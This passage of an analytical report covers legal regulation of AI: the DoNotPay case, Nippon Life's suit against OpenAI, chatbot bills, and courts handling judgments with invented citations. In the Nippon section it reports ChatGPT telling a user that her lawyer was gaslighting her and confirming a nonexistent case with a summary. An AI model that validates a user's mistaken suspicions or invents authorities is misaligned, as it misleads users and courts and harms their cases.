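The best-known federal action against an AI legal service relied on consumer protection law rather than these rules. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer", with deceiving its customers. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" matched a human one in drafting documents and giving advice, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The final order requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). It also forbids the company to advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

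DoNotPay may still sell the service. The FTC objected to the claims made for it, so a company that promised less could have sold the same untested product without facing this charge. A licensing body could have demanded the missing tests at the start. The first of those subscribers had signed up more than three years before the commission approved the order.

### Nippon Life against OpenAI

A lawsuit in Chicago now raises the question of whether the supplier of a general chatbot practises law. Nippon Life (2026), an American insurer with a Japanese parent, filed the complaint on 4 March 2026. The facts below are its allegations, except for the court's rulings in the earlier case.

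Graciela Dela Torre claimed disability benefits under her employer's policy and sued Nippon when it stopped paying. They settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he replied that this was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired her lawyers.

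With ChatGPT's help, Dela Torre drafted a motion to reopen the case, followed by 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. The judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025, holding that "second thoughts are not a valid reason". Dela Torre then added Nippon to a second lawsuit, in which she filed 44 motions and similar requests, and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, which does not exist. When someone later asked ChatGPT whether it knew the case, it answered yes and gave a summary.

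Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, assisting her abuse of the court's process, and practising law without a licence. According to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, Nippon seeks $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, a declaration that OpenAI broke the licensing law, and a permanent order barring OpenAI from providing legal assistance in Illinois.

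In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*) and that Nippon should direct its complaint at users who misuse the tool (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). OpenAI also contends that ChatGPT, which predicts sequences of words, cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon answers that the defendant is the company, which trained the model and monitors its chats. It has also pointed to OpenAI's account of an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. In that account, OpenAI described a model as "knowing" certain facts and acting on them deliberately. By 9 October 2026, both sides had filed their arguments on the motion, and the case was still pending.

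Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting "to have its cake and eat it too", because it praises ChatGPT as an aid to people without lawyers while insisting that the program cannot give legal advice. These positions are easier to reconcile on the question of intent, since a useful tool need not intend anything, than on the question of licensing, where the court has to decide whether a company practises law when its software drafts a motion for a particular person's dispute. A friend of Dela Torre's who had drafted such a motion for her would have broken the law. Nippon has made its case harder to win by relying on the older Illinois statute, which legislators wrote for unlicensed individuals, and leaving out the 1917 ban on corporations.

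Licensing rules exist to protect clients, but the plaintiff here is the client's opponent, and the order it seeks would also stop people in Illinois with sound claims and no lawyer from getting OpenAI's help. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the real issue is product design. On this view, people turn to chatbots because the legal system fails them, and OpenAI met that demand with a product it had not designed to do the job safely. The complaint offers some support for this. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, but that change does not prevent the chatbot from answering. Garfield's software, by contrast, cannot propose a case even if the client asks for one.

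### State bills and the Utah and Arizona experiments

State legislators have started to write rules specifically for chatbots. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) count 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, though most concern matters such as children's safety. Colorado's HB 1263 is the only enacted law they mark as covering professional services such as law and finance.

New York's bill S7263 has attracted the most argument over legal advice. The version that the law firm Perkins Coie analysed in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* would bar chatbots from giving "substantive" responses that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave them. Users could sue the business that runs the chatbot for their actual losses, and a notice that the chatbot is not human would be no defence. A developer that only licenses its model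 to that business would not be liable. A Senate committee approved the bill by six to none in February 2026, but it has not passed. The Senate later amended it, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June.

*New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg Government column, accepts that a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer and invents a bar number is dangerous. But it objects that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and legal practice begins. A company facing that uncertainty might well refuse every legal question, including simple ones that chatbots answer correctly.

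An Illinois bill avoids that boundary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), as introduced, would bar a business from disclaiming liability when its chatbot gives materially wrong or misleading information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm. The chatbot could still discuss law, and the business would pay for the harm. However, the user would have to find out that the answer was wrong and prove the harm it caused.

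Utah and Arizona have tried to let new providers into the legal market. In autumn 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which approved businesses work under relaxed rules while a regulator monitors the results. IAALS's *Utah interim outcomes evaluation* describes it as the first of its kind for legal services in the United States. The sandbox admitted firms with non-lawyer owners and services that non-lawyers provide. Arizona also licenses businesses with non-lawyer owners. LawSites' *Five years after reform, Stanford study offers comprehensive look at legal innovation* (2025) reports that 21 of them, about a sixth, are "law companies" such as LegalZoom, which combine document software with direct legal services.

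Neither result is strong evidence about AI that works alone. The Stanford researchers found no business in Utah's sandbox using highly innovative software without a lawyer's oversight. A preliminary report from Utah Courts (2026) likewise calls the sandbox's lessons on technology "useful but limited", since few participants used advanced AI for core legal decisions without involving lawyers. One likely reason is that a company with a general chatbot can reach people in Utah without applying to anyone. The burden of regulation therefore falls mostly on the companies most willing to follow the rules. Utah Courts' *AI & Legal Technology* (2026), a committee draft of August 2026, reports that regulation deters some developers from building legal tools, while other AI tools are already in use outside the rules and may be harming consumers now.

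### Whether licensing protects clients or lawyers

The case for licensing begins with clients' difficulty in judging legal advice. A person who buys bad advice may learn that it was bad only when a judge dismisses the claim, and may even then blame the judge. If clients cannot tell good advice from bad, suppliers have little commercial reason to pay for better. According to Nippon, Dela Torre's lawyer correctly told her that the case was over, but a chatbot told her that the lawyer was manipulating her, and she believed the chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that bad advice also costs opponents money, because they have to answer every defective filing.

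Critics reply that lawyers who control entry to their own market protect their income and leave most people without help. Nicastro (2026) makes this criticism of S7263 in *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*. Utah's committee also heard about the protectionist roots of Rule 5.4, which bars non-lawyers from owning law firms. Before the rule existed, automobile clubs had provided legal services to members. Even the SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, said of Garfield that "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" when so many people and small businesses struggle to get legal services.

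Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare the chatbot with a competent lawyer or with no lawyer at all. It may look reckless next to a competent lawyer, but a lawyer was never available for many of these disputes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) gives the example of Joe, whose airline cancels a $50 flight and will not refund it. A lawyer would cost $500, so Joe gives up or accepts very little. If an AI service costs $10, suing is worthwhile whenever his chance of winning is above 20%, even if the advice is mediocre.

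That calculation fails if bad advice can cost Joe more than the fee. Suppose he has a 60% chance of winning, so the claim is worth $30 to him, or $20 after the fee. If there is also a 5% chance that the software invents a case and the judge orders him to pay $1,000, that risk costs him $50 on average, and he should not sue. American courts have penalised people without lawyers for such AI errors, and Joe probably does not know it. The access argument is therefore strongest where the worst outcome is losing a small claim, which is roughly the market that Garfield entered. It is much weaker in an immigration or custody case, where no later payment can make up for the mistake.

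Unauthorised-practice rules handle this badly because they depend on who gives the advice, not how good it is, so they treat an excellent program and a dangerous one alike. The rules also do not seem to have kept AI out of the courts. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Licensing a defined product answers more of the critics' case, since the SRA could examine what Garfield's software does and then authorise it. But it then matters that the regulator is independent of the profession, because a body that lawyers control could use an eight-month examination to keep competitors out.

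### Insurance in place of a lawyer's review

Amir and colleagues propose an alternative to requiring a lawyer to approve every output. They argue that mandatory review makes a service too expensive for its intended users, limits how many people it can help, and gives false comfort when reviewers become complacent or overloaded. Lawsuits are no substitute, because users would need legal help they could not afford and would struggle to prove how an opaque system caused their loss. Many suppliers also disclaim liability in their terms, and a small start-up may not have the money to pay.

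Under their scheme, a company would buy liability insurance before offering its service to the public. A user who suffered a loss would claim from the insurer through a standard procedure instead of suing. If an error led a court to dismiss a user's $5,000 claim, the user might receive the full amount, with the company bearing the first $1,000 as a deductible. The insurer would monitor the system through automated audits, random samples and complaints, and charge higher premiums for services that made more mistakes. This would give the company a reason to reduce errors even if its customers never noticed them.

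To set a premium, an insurer must estimate how often errors happen and what each one costs. Say 10,000 people use a service for claims of $2,000 each, and the software misses the deadline in 1% of cases. The insurer would expect to pay for 100 lost claims, or $200,000, which comes to $20 a user before its own costs and profit. A user with a $2,000 claim could afford that, although it is more than Garfield charges for a letter before action.

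But the error rate may not stay at 1%. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's rate of false citations rose again in a later version, so past error rates can be a poor guide to future risk. Human lawyers also mostly make separate mistakes, whereas a software update that introduced the wrong time limit could cause all 10,000 users to lose their claims at once. The bill would be $20 million, a hundred times what the insurer had allowed for. The insurer would have to cap its total exposure or buy insurance of its own, and a low cap would leave users unprotected in the worst case.

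Losses are also hard to value. A $5,000 claim with a 60% chance of success was worth about $3,000 before the error. Paying the full $5,000 is simple, but it leaves the user better off than a fair trial would have on average. Paying $3,000 requires someone to judge the merits of the lost case, so lawyers would still be needed, though only for claims that have gone wrong.

Amir and colleagues acknowledge that AI's unpredictability is a problem for insurers, and would start by covering errors that are easy to identify and price, such as missed deadlines or filing in the wrong court. They point to cyber insurance, where some insurers scan their customers' systems and one threatens to double the premium of a customer who insists on breach-prone software. Garfield is a closer example, because it cannot practise without the compulsory minimum cover, so at least one insurer has presumably priced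 its risk. But that insurer took on a service with a £10,000 ceiling, no case law and solicitors who answer for its output. Nobody has shown that a chatbot which answers any legal question from anyone could get cover at a price its users could afford.

The proposal also covers only users' own financial losses. It would not pay Nippon's costs of answering Dela Torre's filings, and Dela Torre could not have claimed for advice she still believed. For narrow services, though, insurance could replace some of the lawyer's checking, provided a legislature or regulator made it a condition of sale. Amir and colleagues leave open whether insurance should be compulsory. If it is voluntary, the suppliers with the worst error rates have the most to gain from going without it and keeping their disclaimers.

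## Judgments that cited invented cases in South Africa and India

When a judge cites an invented case, the sanctions and licences that control lawyers are of little use. The ruling already binds the parties, the winning side doesn't want to reopen it, and the person who would normally punish a false citation is the one who wrote it. In July 2026, appeal judges in South Africa and India each dealt with such a ruling. The South African judges upheld the ruling before them, and one of them decided to report its author to a regulator. The Indian judges overturned theirs and ordered a new hearing, but did not refer the judges who wrote it for discipline.

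### A dispute over school fees

The parents in the South African case, *FJL v TGO* (Wright, 2026), divorced in 2019. A settlement that the court had made binding required the father to pay for the two children's private schooling. He stopped paying the school in March 2025, and in November he urgently asked the High Court in Johannesburg to let him move the children to a public school. On 4 December an acting judge refused and ordered the parents to keep the children at their existing school. Acting judges sit temporarily, and many are practising lawyers.

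The father wanted to appeal. In South Africa that requires permission, and asking for permission suspends the order. The mother therefore applied to have the order enforced in the meantime. She had to show exceptional circumstances, irreparable harm to the children if the order stayed suspended, and no irreparable harm to the father if it was enforced. On 24 March 2026 the same acting judge refused the father permission to appeal and granted the mother's application. The father then had an automatic right to an urgent appeal to three judges against the enforcement order.

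The March judgment contained many wrong references, some of them on the meaning of "exceptional circumstances".

| What the acting judge cited | What a reader finds |
|---|---|
| *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA* [2023] 4 All SA 289 (C) | No such case |
| *Tyte Security Services*, at [2021] ZASCA 168 | A different case, *Masako v Masako*; the real *Tyte* ruling dates from 2024 |
| *Knoop v Gupta*, at 2021 (3) SA 88, on exceptional circumstances | The wrong one of two *Knoop* judgments, which does not discuss the subject |
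| A passage from *Ntlemeza v Helen Suzman Foundation* | A real case, but the quoted words come from two others |

*Lubbe* appears in five paragraphs of the judgment. Most of the other errors that Judge Ingrid Opperman listed on appeal involve real cases with wrong references or misplaced quotations, and people make some of these mistakes without AI. Opperman herself refers to 11 discrepancies but lists 12, and she dates the same law report to 2014 in one place and 2024 in another. But someone who miscopies a reference starts from a real case, so carelessness is a poor explanation for *Lubbe*.

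The father's lawyers set out the errors in a note to the court shortly before the appeal hearing on 12 May. Opperman had a court researcher check the list, and the senior librarian of the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed it. The mother's lawyers accepted it too, even though the errors damaged a judgment in their favour. The acting judge had recorded in some places that the mother's junior counsel supplied the references. The father's lawyers agreed that she had not, which protected her from blame for the errors.

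### One order, two sets of reasons

All three appeal judges upheld the order on 31 July. Wright's judgment, with which Judge Mahosi agreed, was only 20 paragraphs long. Wright found that the children were settled, that moving them during the school year would harm them, and that the father was wealthy enough to pay. Both sides accepted that the errors had not made the order void. If it had been void, there would have been nothing to appeal against. Wright therefore saw no need to "enter the lists about AI".

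Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She called AI the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe* but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She had not asked him, because she thought it improper to settle the matter in a conversation that the parties and their lawyers could not hear.

She then said that if a machine had been the "true decision maker", this would have broken the judge's oath of office and infringed section 34 of South Africa's Constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. This part of her judgment does not bind later courts, because only she wrote it and the result did not depend on it.

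There was no proof that a machine had decided the case, so Opperman accepted a narrower argument from the father's counsel. The acting judge had applied law that did not exist or came from the wrong cases, and the father was entitled to a decision on the real law. Opperman therefore considered the mother's application afresh, and the mother won again. Opperman found that the father had created the crisis himself by stopping the fees while his separate request to reduce his maintenance payments was still pending. He had also spent R623,237 on business-class flights for a five-day trip with the children, whose school fees for 2026 were R379,500. The move would have put them into classes taught in Afrikaans, a language in which they had never had lessons.

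The two judges disagreed about the law. Wright read "exceptional" as covering circumstances that are common but important enough to the children. Opperman thought this conflicted with a Supreme Court of Appeal ruling, and quoted the passage. Readers can look up that passage and decide who is right, but they can't check *Lubbe* in the same way. Opperman considers it an essential quality of law that "others must be able to find it and check it".

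### Who disciplines an acting judge

Opperman thought the errors amounted to a prima facie case of professional misconduct, meaning one strong enough to require an answer. The Judicial Conduct Committee and the Legal Practice Council could each hear it. The Committee handles complaints against judges and is part of the Judicial Service Commission, which helps to select them. The Council regulates advocates and attorneys.

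The committee formally has jurisdiction over acting judges. The statute that created it defines "judge" to include anyone performing judicial duties in an acting capacity, and the Code of Judicial Conduct applies to acting judges too. The committee has considered complaints against several of them. Broughton (2026), in *Acting judge told to explain possible AI ‘hallucinations’ in judgment*, reports that the commission "had no authority" over acting judges, but Opperman described the gap as practical rather than purely jurisdictional.

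The gap comes from the way acting judges are appointed. The justice minister appoints them after consulting the senior judge of the court, and the commission plays no part. The Constitutional Court approved this in 1996, because courts often need acting judges urgently and a large commission cannot meet each time. It found sufficient safeguards in the oath, the constitutional protection of the courts and the minister's lack of control over who hears which case. These protect an acting judge from the government but provide no way to deal with misconduct, a question that was not before the court. The constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. Once an acting judge's term ends, they have no judicial post to be removed from, and if they never apply for a permanent one, they may never have to face the commission.

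Declining to reappoint an acting judge is the easy response, but Opperman rejected it as a form of accountability because it imposes no sanction and puts no findings on the public record. It also doesn't protect clients, since the judge returns to practice as a lawyer. An innocent judge would never get a chance to clear their name.

Opperman chose the Legal Practice Council because acting judges remain enrolled as lawyers while they sit, so it can discipline them before, during and after their time on the bench. She linked the two roles through the oath, in which an acting judge swears to administer justice according to the law. Relying on invented law breaks that oath and can also be conduct unworthy of a lawyer. The Judicial Conduct Committee could still act afterwards. She thought Parliament ought to give the commission clear power over acting judges, with sanctions that still apply after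 their terms end, but she had to work with the law as it stood.

The weakness of her solution is that a body that regulates lawyers would be investigating how someone performed as a judge, and acting judges might become cautious if disappointed litigants could use that body to attack their decisions. She reduced that risk by referring only the checking of authorities and leaving the merits of the order to the appeal. The referral also leaves the acting judge under suspicion until the council reports. By late October, Broughton (2026), writing in *South Africa* about a different ruling, was describing this as a case in which an acting judge "was found to have used AI hallucinations", although Opperman had made no such finding.

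### The judges' plan to govern their own AI

The court had told acting judges in their induction programme to use AI with extreme caution and not to rely on it for citations or case summaries. It also referred them to British and UNESCO guidance, since South Africa has none of its own. If the acting judge did use AI, this advice failed much as Sullivan & Cromwell's office manual did, because nothing prevented him from issuing the judgment without checking it.

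At their 2026 conference, South Africa's judges resolved that the judiciary would keep ownership and governance of the development, purchase and use of AI in the courts. This would prevent the government, which is often a litigant, from controlling the tools. The judges plan to start with recording and transcription, translation, case management and document summaries. They also asked a judicial steering committee to finish an AI policy that separates administrative work from deciding cases and specifies permitted and prohibited uses.

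The policy is late, and the judiciary has not published the draft. Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, reports that in early October a High Court judge told the Judicial Service Commission that the draft was still being finalised, after concerns about governance and data security. *The right to a human judge*, an article by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, cites media reports that the draft would require judges to disclose when generative AI contributed materially to a court document, including which tool they used and what it contributed.

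One judge has already done this voluntarily. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, a borrower claimed that the bank had ignored some of his payments on a Mercedes. Mawson reports that the judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile his records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment, and said she had examined the result and was satisfied that it was accurate. The borrower lost the car, but because of the disclosure he knows which calculation to check if he thinks it is wrong.

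Checking references before a judgment is delivered could stop a judge from citing an invented case, which a disclosure rule would not do. Opperman's researcher verified the list of errors between the filing of the father's note and the hearing, so the court evidently had staff who could have looked up the references in March. Requiring this check before any judgment goes out would take some staff time on every case. It would also catch human errors, and nobody would have to establish whether the judge had used AI.

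### India's rule that a tainted ruling is no decision

The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) concerns Essel Infraprojects, a company that had guaranteed another company's loans. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal agreed in August 2024. A suspended director of Essel appealed, arguing that corporate restructuring had moved the liability to another company and that a later loan letter did not mention the guarantee. An appellate tribunal rejected the appeal in September 2025.

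In the Supreme Court, the director's counsel, Madhavi Divan, pointed out that the authorities behind the first ruling were false. The judges checked all six and found that three references led to no case. Two were correct references to real cases, but the quoted paragraphs did not exist. The sixth reference belonged to a case with a different name, and the quoted paragraph was invented. The bank filed an affidavit saying that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

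The appellate tribunal had listed the six cases in its own judgment without noticing anything wrong, so the appeal failed to catch errors that someone could have found by looking the cases up. The Supreme Court explained that judges trust lawyers to cite real cases and would face hardship if they had to verify each one. That explains why a lawyer's false citation might get through, but these citations came from a tribunal.

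The two Supreme Court judges held that a ruling that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material affected the outcome directly or indirectly. They said a court must set such a ruling aside "even if an iota" of invented material entered the decision. They cancelled both rulings, expressed no view on who should win, and told the first tribunal to decide the bank's application again, preferably within two weeks. Until then, the parties had to leave everything as it was.

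The judges accepted AI as an aid to judging if a human stays in the loop at every stage, and called Garfield's licence and its win in court possibly "even inspiring". They also wrote that judicial orders cannot control AI. In their view, control depends on staying "two steps ahead" of the technology through public policy and enforceable rules that India was still preparing.

They told the Bar Council of India to set up a committee on lawyers who cite invented cases and to prescribe penalties. They called a judge's reliance on such material a serious lapse, but gave no similar instruction about judges or tribunal members. In the case before them, the tribunal had made the error and the lawyers apparently had not.

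### Comparing the two remedies

Opperman quoted the Indian rule at length but did not follow it. Under that rule, if AI had invented *Lubbe*, citing that one case would have been enough to void the March order. The mother would have had to apply again, with the December order still suspended. The July appeal judgment came more than four months after the March ruling, so a new hearing and another appeal could easily have lasted beyond the end of the school year. By then the order would have been of little use to the boy, who was in his last year of primary school.

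The Indian judges tried to limit the delay with their two-week target, but it is only a preference. The bank had obtained its first ruling almost two years earlier. It may well win again, since the appellate tribunal also relied on a clause saying that the guarantee would survive a merger. If so, the bank will have waited and paid for another hearing because of citations it did not supply. The director may also have a good defence that the tribunal failed to consider properly because of its invented precedents, and the Supreme Court left that question open.

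Suppose 20 rulings cite an invented case and 15 of them still reach the right result. The Indian rule would require 20 new hearings, 15 of which would change only the reasons. If appeal judges instead decide each case again on the real law, as Opperman did, the 15 correct orders stand and the other five are overturned. This works when the dispute depends on documents and law, because appeal judges can read both. It works less well when the result depends on which witness the first judge believed, because the appeal judges did not see the witnesses. A new hearing is safer in that situation, since a judge who did not read the authorities may not have weighed the evidence properly either.

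Under India's strict rule, a losing party who finds one invented case gets a second chance, so every losing party has a reason to check every reference. The father in Johannesburg exposed a dozen errors, but he still lost and had to pay the mother's legal costs. The next party in his position may decide that checking is not worth the money. Appeal judges could encourage checking without cancelling sound orders, for example by not making the party who found the errors pay the other side's costs.

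It is harder to say which approach deters judges more. Cancelling a ruling embarrasses the judge, but the parties bear the delay and expense. A disciplinary complaint affects the judge personally, and an acting judge could lose the right to practise law. That is a reason to combine Opperman's referral with whatever the court decides about the order. The Indian rule may also tempt lawyers to misbehave. It applies to invented precedents whoever introduced them, so a lawyer could include one in an argument, hope that the judge copies it, and use it to have the ruling cancelled if the client loses. That would be misconduct, but a court would find it difficult to distinguish from carelessness.

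The word "iota" is also hard to apply, because a typing error in a reference is not a hallucination, yet both lead the reader to the wrong page. Someone has to decide which errors count, and three judges in Johannesburg who had an agreed list of errors did not establish whether AI had caused them. Under a workable rule, an appeal court would set aside a ruling if invented material supported a necessary step in the reasoning, or if there was too much of it for the court to trust that the judge had considered the case. Minor errors would only need to be corrected.

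Courts can sometimes intervene before a case that relies on invented authorities is decided. *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (Moyo, 2026) reports that a South African Labour Court judge paused a municipal disciplinary hearing because its chairperson's rulings appeared to rest on invented authorities. In October 2026 another Labour Court judge stopped an arbitration between the South African Post Office and six dismissed workers. Broughton reports that the official in charge had let the claims proceed by relying on a Constitutional Court judgment that does not exist, and that its reference belonged to a case about spousal visas. The judge called the ruling a "nullity" because the Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure that protects a struggling company from legal proceedings, and not because the precedent was invented. The workers' claims had to wait, so cancelling the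 ruling deprived nobody of a result they should have had.

### The case for a right to a human judge

Opperman's remarks about a machine as decision-maker raise the question of whether the losing party would have any reason to complain if an AI system wrote a judgment with accurate citations and sound reasoning. Neither case had to settle that question.

Webber Wentzel argues that South African law already gives litigants a right to a human judge. The Constitution provides for the appointment of a suitably qualified "woman or man" as a judicial officer, who must swear an oath. The Constitutional Court has also held that judges account for their decisions by giving reasons, and in *Vodacom v Makate* (2025) that a fair hearing includes a duty of proper consideration. If the court itself must consider the case, a judge who signs reasons produced elsewhere has not fulfilled that duty. *Makate*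 concerned a court that had failed to consider material at all, so applying it to AI would extend the ruling, though only slightly.

This right would not prevent judges from using AI for research or summaries. Opperman contrasts AI as an assistant with AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". The hard cases fall between these two roles, for example when a judge reads a complete AI draft, agrees with it and changes two sentences. Milo (2026) argues in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that what matters is whether the judge has effectively outsourced the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal has asked a similar question about an arbitrator whose assistant drafted the award.

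Joseph Avery, who teaches business law and psychology at the University of Miami, distinguishes "easy" problems from a "hard" one in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026). He calls problems such as bias, accuracy and transparency "easy" because we can at least imagine what would solve them. The "hard" problem is whether machine-made law can be as legitimate as human-made law, even if the words are identical. Most people would accept a good result from a robot surgeon, but law may be different because its authority may depend partly on how people make it.

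Avery gives two kinds of reasons for thinking so. The first concerns deliberation. He imagines a woman who goes to court to contest a fine. A system could apply the rules to her statement without error, but at a hearing she can also expect someone to listen to her, explain how they treated her arguments, and take responsibility for the decision. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale similarly argues that due process consists partly of one person answering another in good faith. The second is that judging sometimes requires moral judgment. When the rules don't settle a case, a judge has to choose between competing values, and some philosophers think that only a conscious being can hold a moral reason as its own or deserve blame for a bad one. Avery presents both views without claiming that they are proved, and notes that AI systems might turn out to be conscious.

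He also has some experimental evidence from an earlier study, in which he gave people the same court ruling about the use of a public park but varied the account of how the court had produced it. The court had either worked alone, used AI for research, or approved an opinion that AI had researched and written. People rated the last version significantly lower for moral authority, power to shape moral beliefs and connection to social norms. Ratings also fell, though by less, when AI had only done research. A parallel experiment with legislation found the same pattern.

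These results show that people care who writes the law, but not that they are right to care. Participants might reasonably suspect that a court which merely approved a machine's draft had not checked it properly, and that suspicion could fade if AI judgments proved reliable. Avery acknowledges that the studies are few and small, and rely mainly on surveys. He also accepts that researchers have not measured a fall in public trust where courts have adopted AI, though he thinks it is too early to be reassured.

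His findings create a difficulty for South Africa's draft disclosure rule, because judges have a reason to keep quiet about AI's help with research if people respect a ruling less when they learn of it. But without disclosure, a right to a human judge is nearly impossible to enforce, since judges' deliberations are confidential and courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Webber Wentzel points out that even with a full list of agreed errors, Opperman had only a plausible explanation for them. New Zealand's guidance does not require judges to disclose their use of a chatbot, while Council of Europe guidelines of December 2025 recognise parties' right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted with. A rule that applied to every judge would at least reduce the loss of respect that follows disclosure, because parties would see how common such help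 is.

### Judging the judge by the opinions

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that a judgment need not come from a human mind and that software should be assessed by its results. If it could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, and its owners could protect it adequately against hacking, he thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge. It would be no less reliable than a human and would cost less. Volokh wrote the article before ChatGPT, and he described it as "more futurism than law as such" in an introductory post on The Volokh Conspiracy, also titled *Chief Justice Robots*.

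The strength of this position is that litigants mostly want correct decisions that they can afford. A human judge who is tired, biased or two years behind with the work also fails them, and the reasons human judges publish may not be their real ones. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) adds an argument based on predictability for textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a law as written. He imagines a country where a public AI system called Judge.AI decides disputes and also tells citizens, before they act, how it would rule. The father in Johannesburg, for example, could have asked whether he was allowed to stop paying the fees before he did so.

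The acting judge's March judgment and the Mumbai tribunal's 2024 ruling would both have failed Volokh's test regardless of who wrote them, because an opinion that cites invented law is a bad opinion. This gives the test a practical advantage over a right to a human judge, because the father could not have proved that anyone had infringed that right. But the test depends on careful evaluators. The Mumbai tribunal's opinion persuaded the appellate tribunal, which repeated its false authorities, so a contest that measured only how convincing an opinion sounds might reward this kind of error. The competition would need to include checks of every source and fact.

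Even with those checks, the quality of a model's opinions does not settle who is responsible for the bad ones. A judge who commits misconduct can lose the right to practise law, but a model has no such right. A court could withdraw the software or hold the supplier liable, and for many purposes that might be enough. However, a faulty model could make the same mistake in every court that uses it, while a faulty judge affects the cases that judge hears. Control of the system would also matter far more than it does now. Volokh's condition about hacking covers intruders, but not a government that owns the model and changes it lawfully.

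The case for a human judge is therefore strongest where the law requires a judgment on which reasonable people could differ, such as what is best for two children, and where the loser needs to know that someone with the power to decide otherwise has listened. It is weaker for an undisputed invoice, where a creditor may care more about getting a decision this month than about who writes it. Parties to an arbitration can agree to give AI a larger role, but a litigant whom the state compels to appear in court has not agreed to this.

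Better models will make this argument more urgent and harder to resolve by appeal. The errors in Johannesburg and Mumbai came to light because the citations were false. Newer models invent fewer cases than the earliest ones did, so a judge who lets a model decide a case in future may leave no false citations to find. A litigant could then prove what the judge had done only from a record that the court had required the judge to keep while writing the judgment.

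## How United States courts govern their own judges' use of AI

Each federal judge in the United States largely decides whether their own law clerks and interns may use AI. In the summer of 2025, two district (trial) judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued orders that contained invented material, then withdrew them. That October, both judges explained what had gone wrong in letters written for Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

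### Two drafts that skipped review

On 30 June, Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company, accused its directors and officers of misleading investors. Three weeks later Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for the company, sent the court a list of errors in the opinion. According to Grassley's (2025) summary, the opinion attributed to the defendants statements they denied making, included quotations that do not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of some of those decisions. Neals withdrew it the day after Lichtman sent the list, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the suit.

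In his letter, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. Neals had banned generative AI for research and drafting, but only verbally. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including a citation-checking program, but this early draft reached the docket, the court's official record of the case, before it had gone through them.

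Wingate was hearing a challenge to House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July he issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the order's errors. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It quoted four phrases, including "critical race theory", that are not in the law, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.

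Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draw together public information from the docket. Here too, an early draft had reached the docket without the usual reviews. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

The judges were less forthcoming before Grassley wrote to them. Neals's corrected opinion has a footnote about a preliminary draft that the court inadvertently issued, but the footnote does not mention ChatGPT. Wingate replaced his order with a corrected version that carried the original filing date. When the state asked him to restore the first version to the docket, he refused and wrote that "No further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

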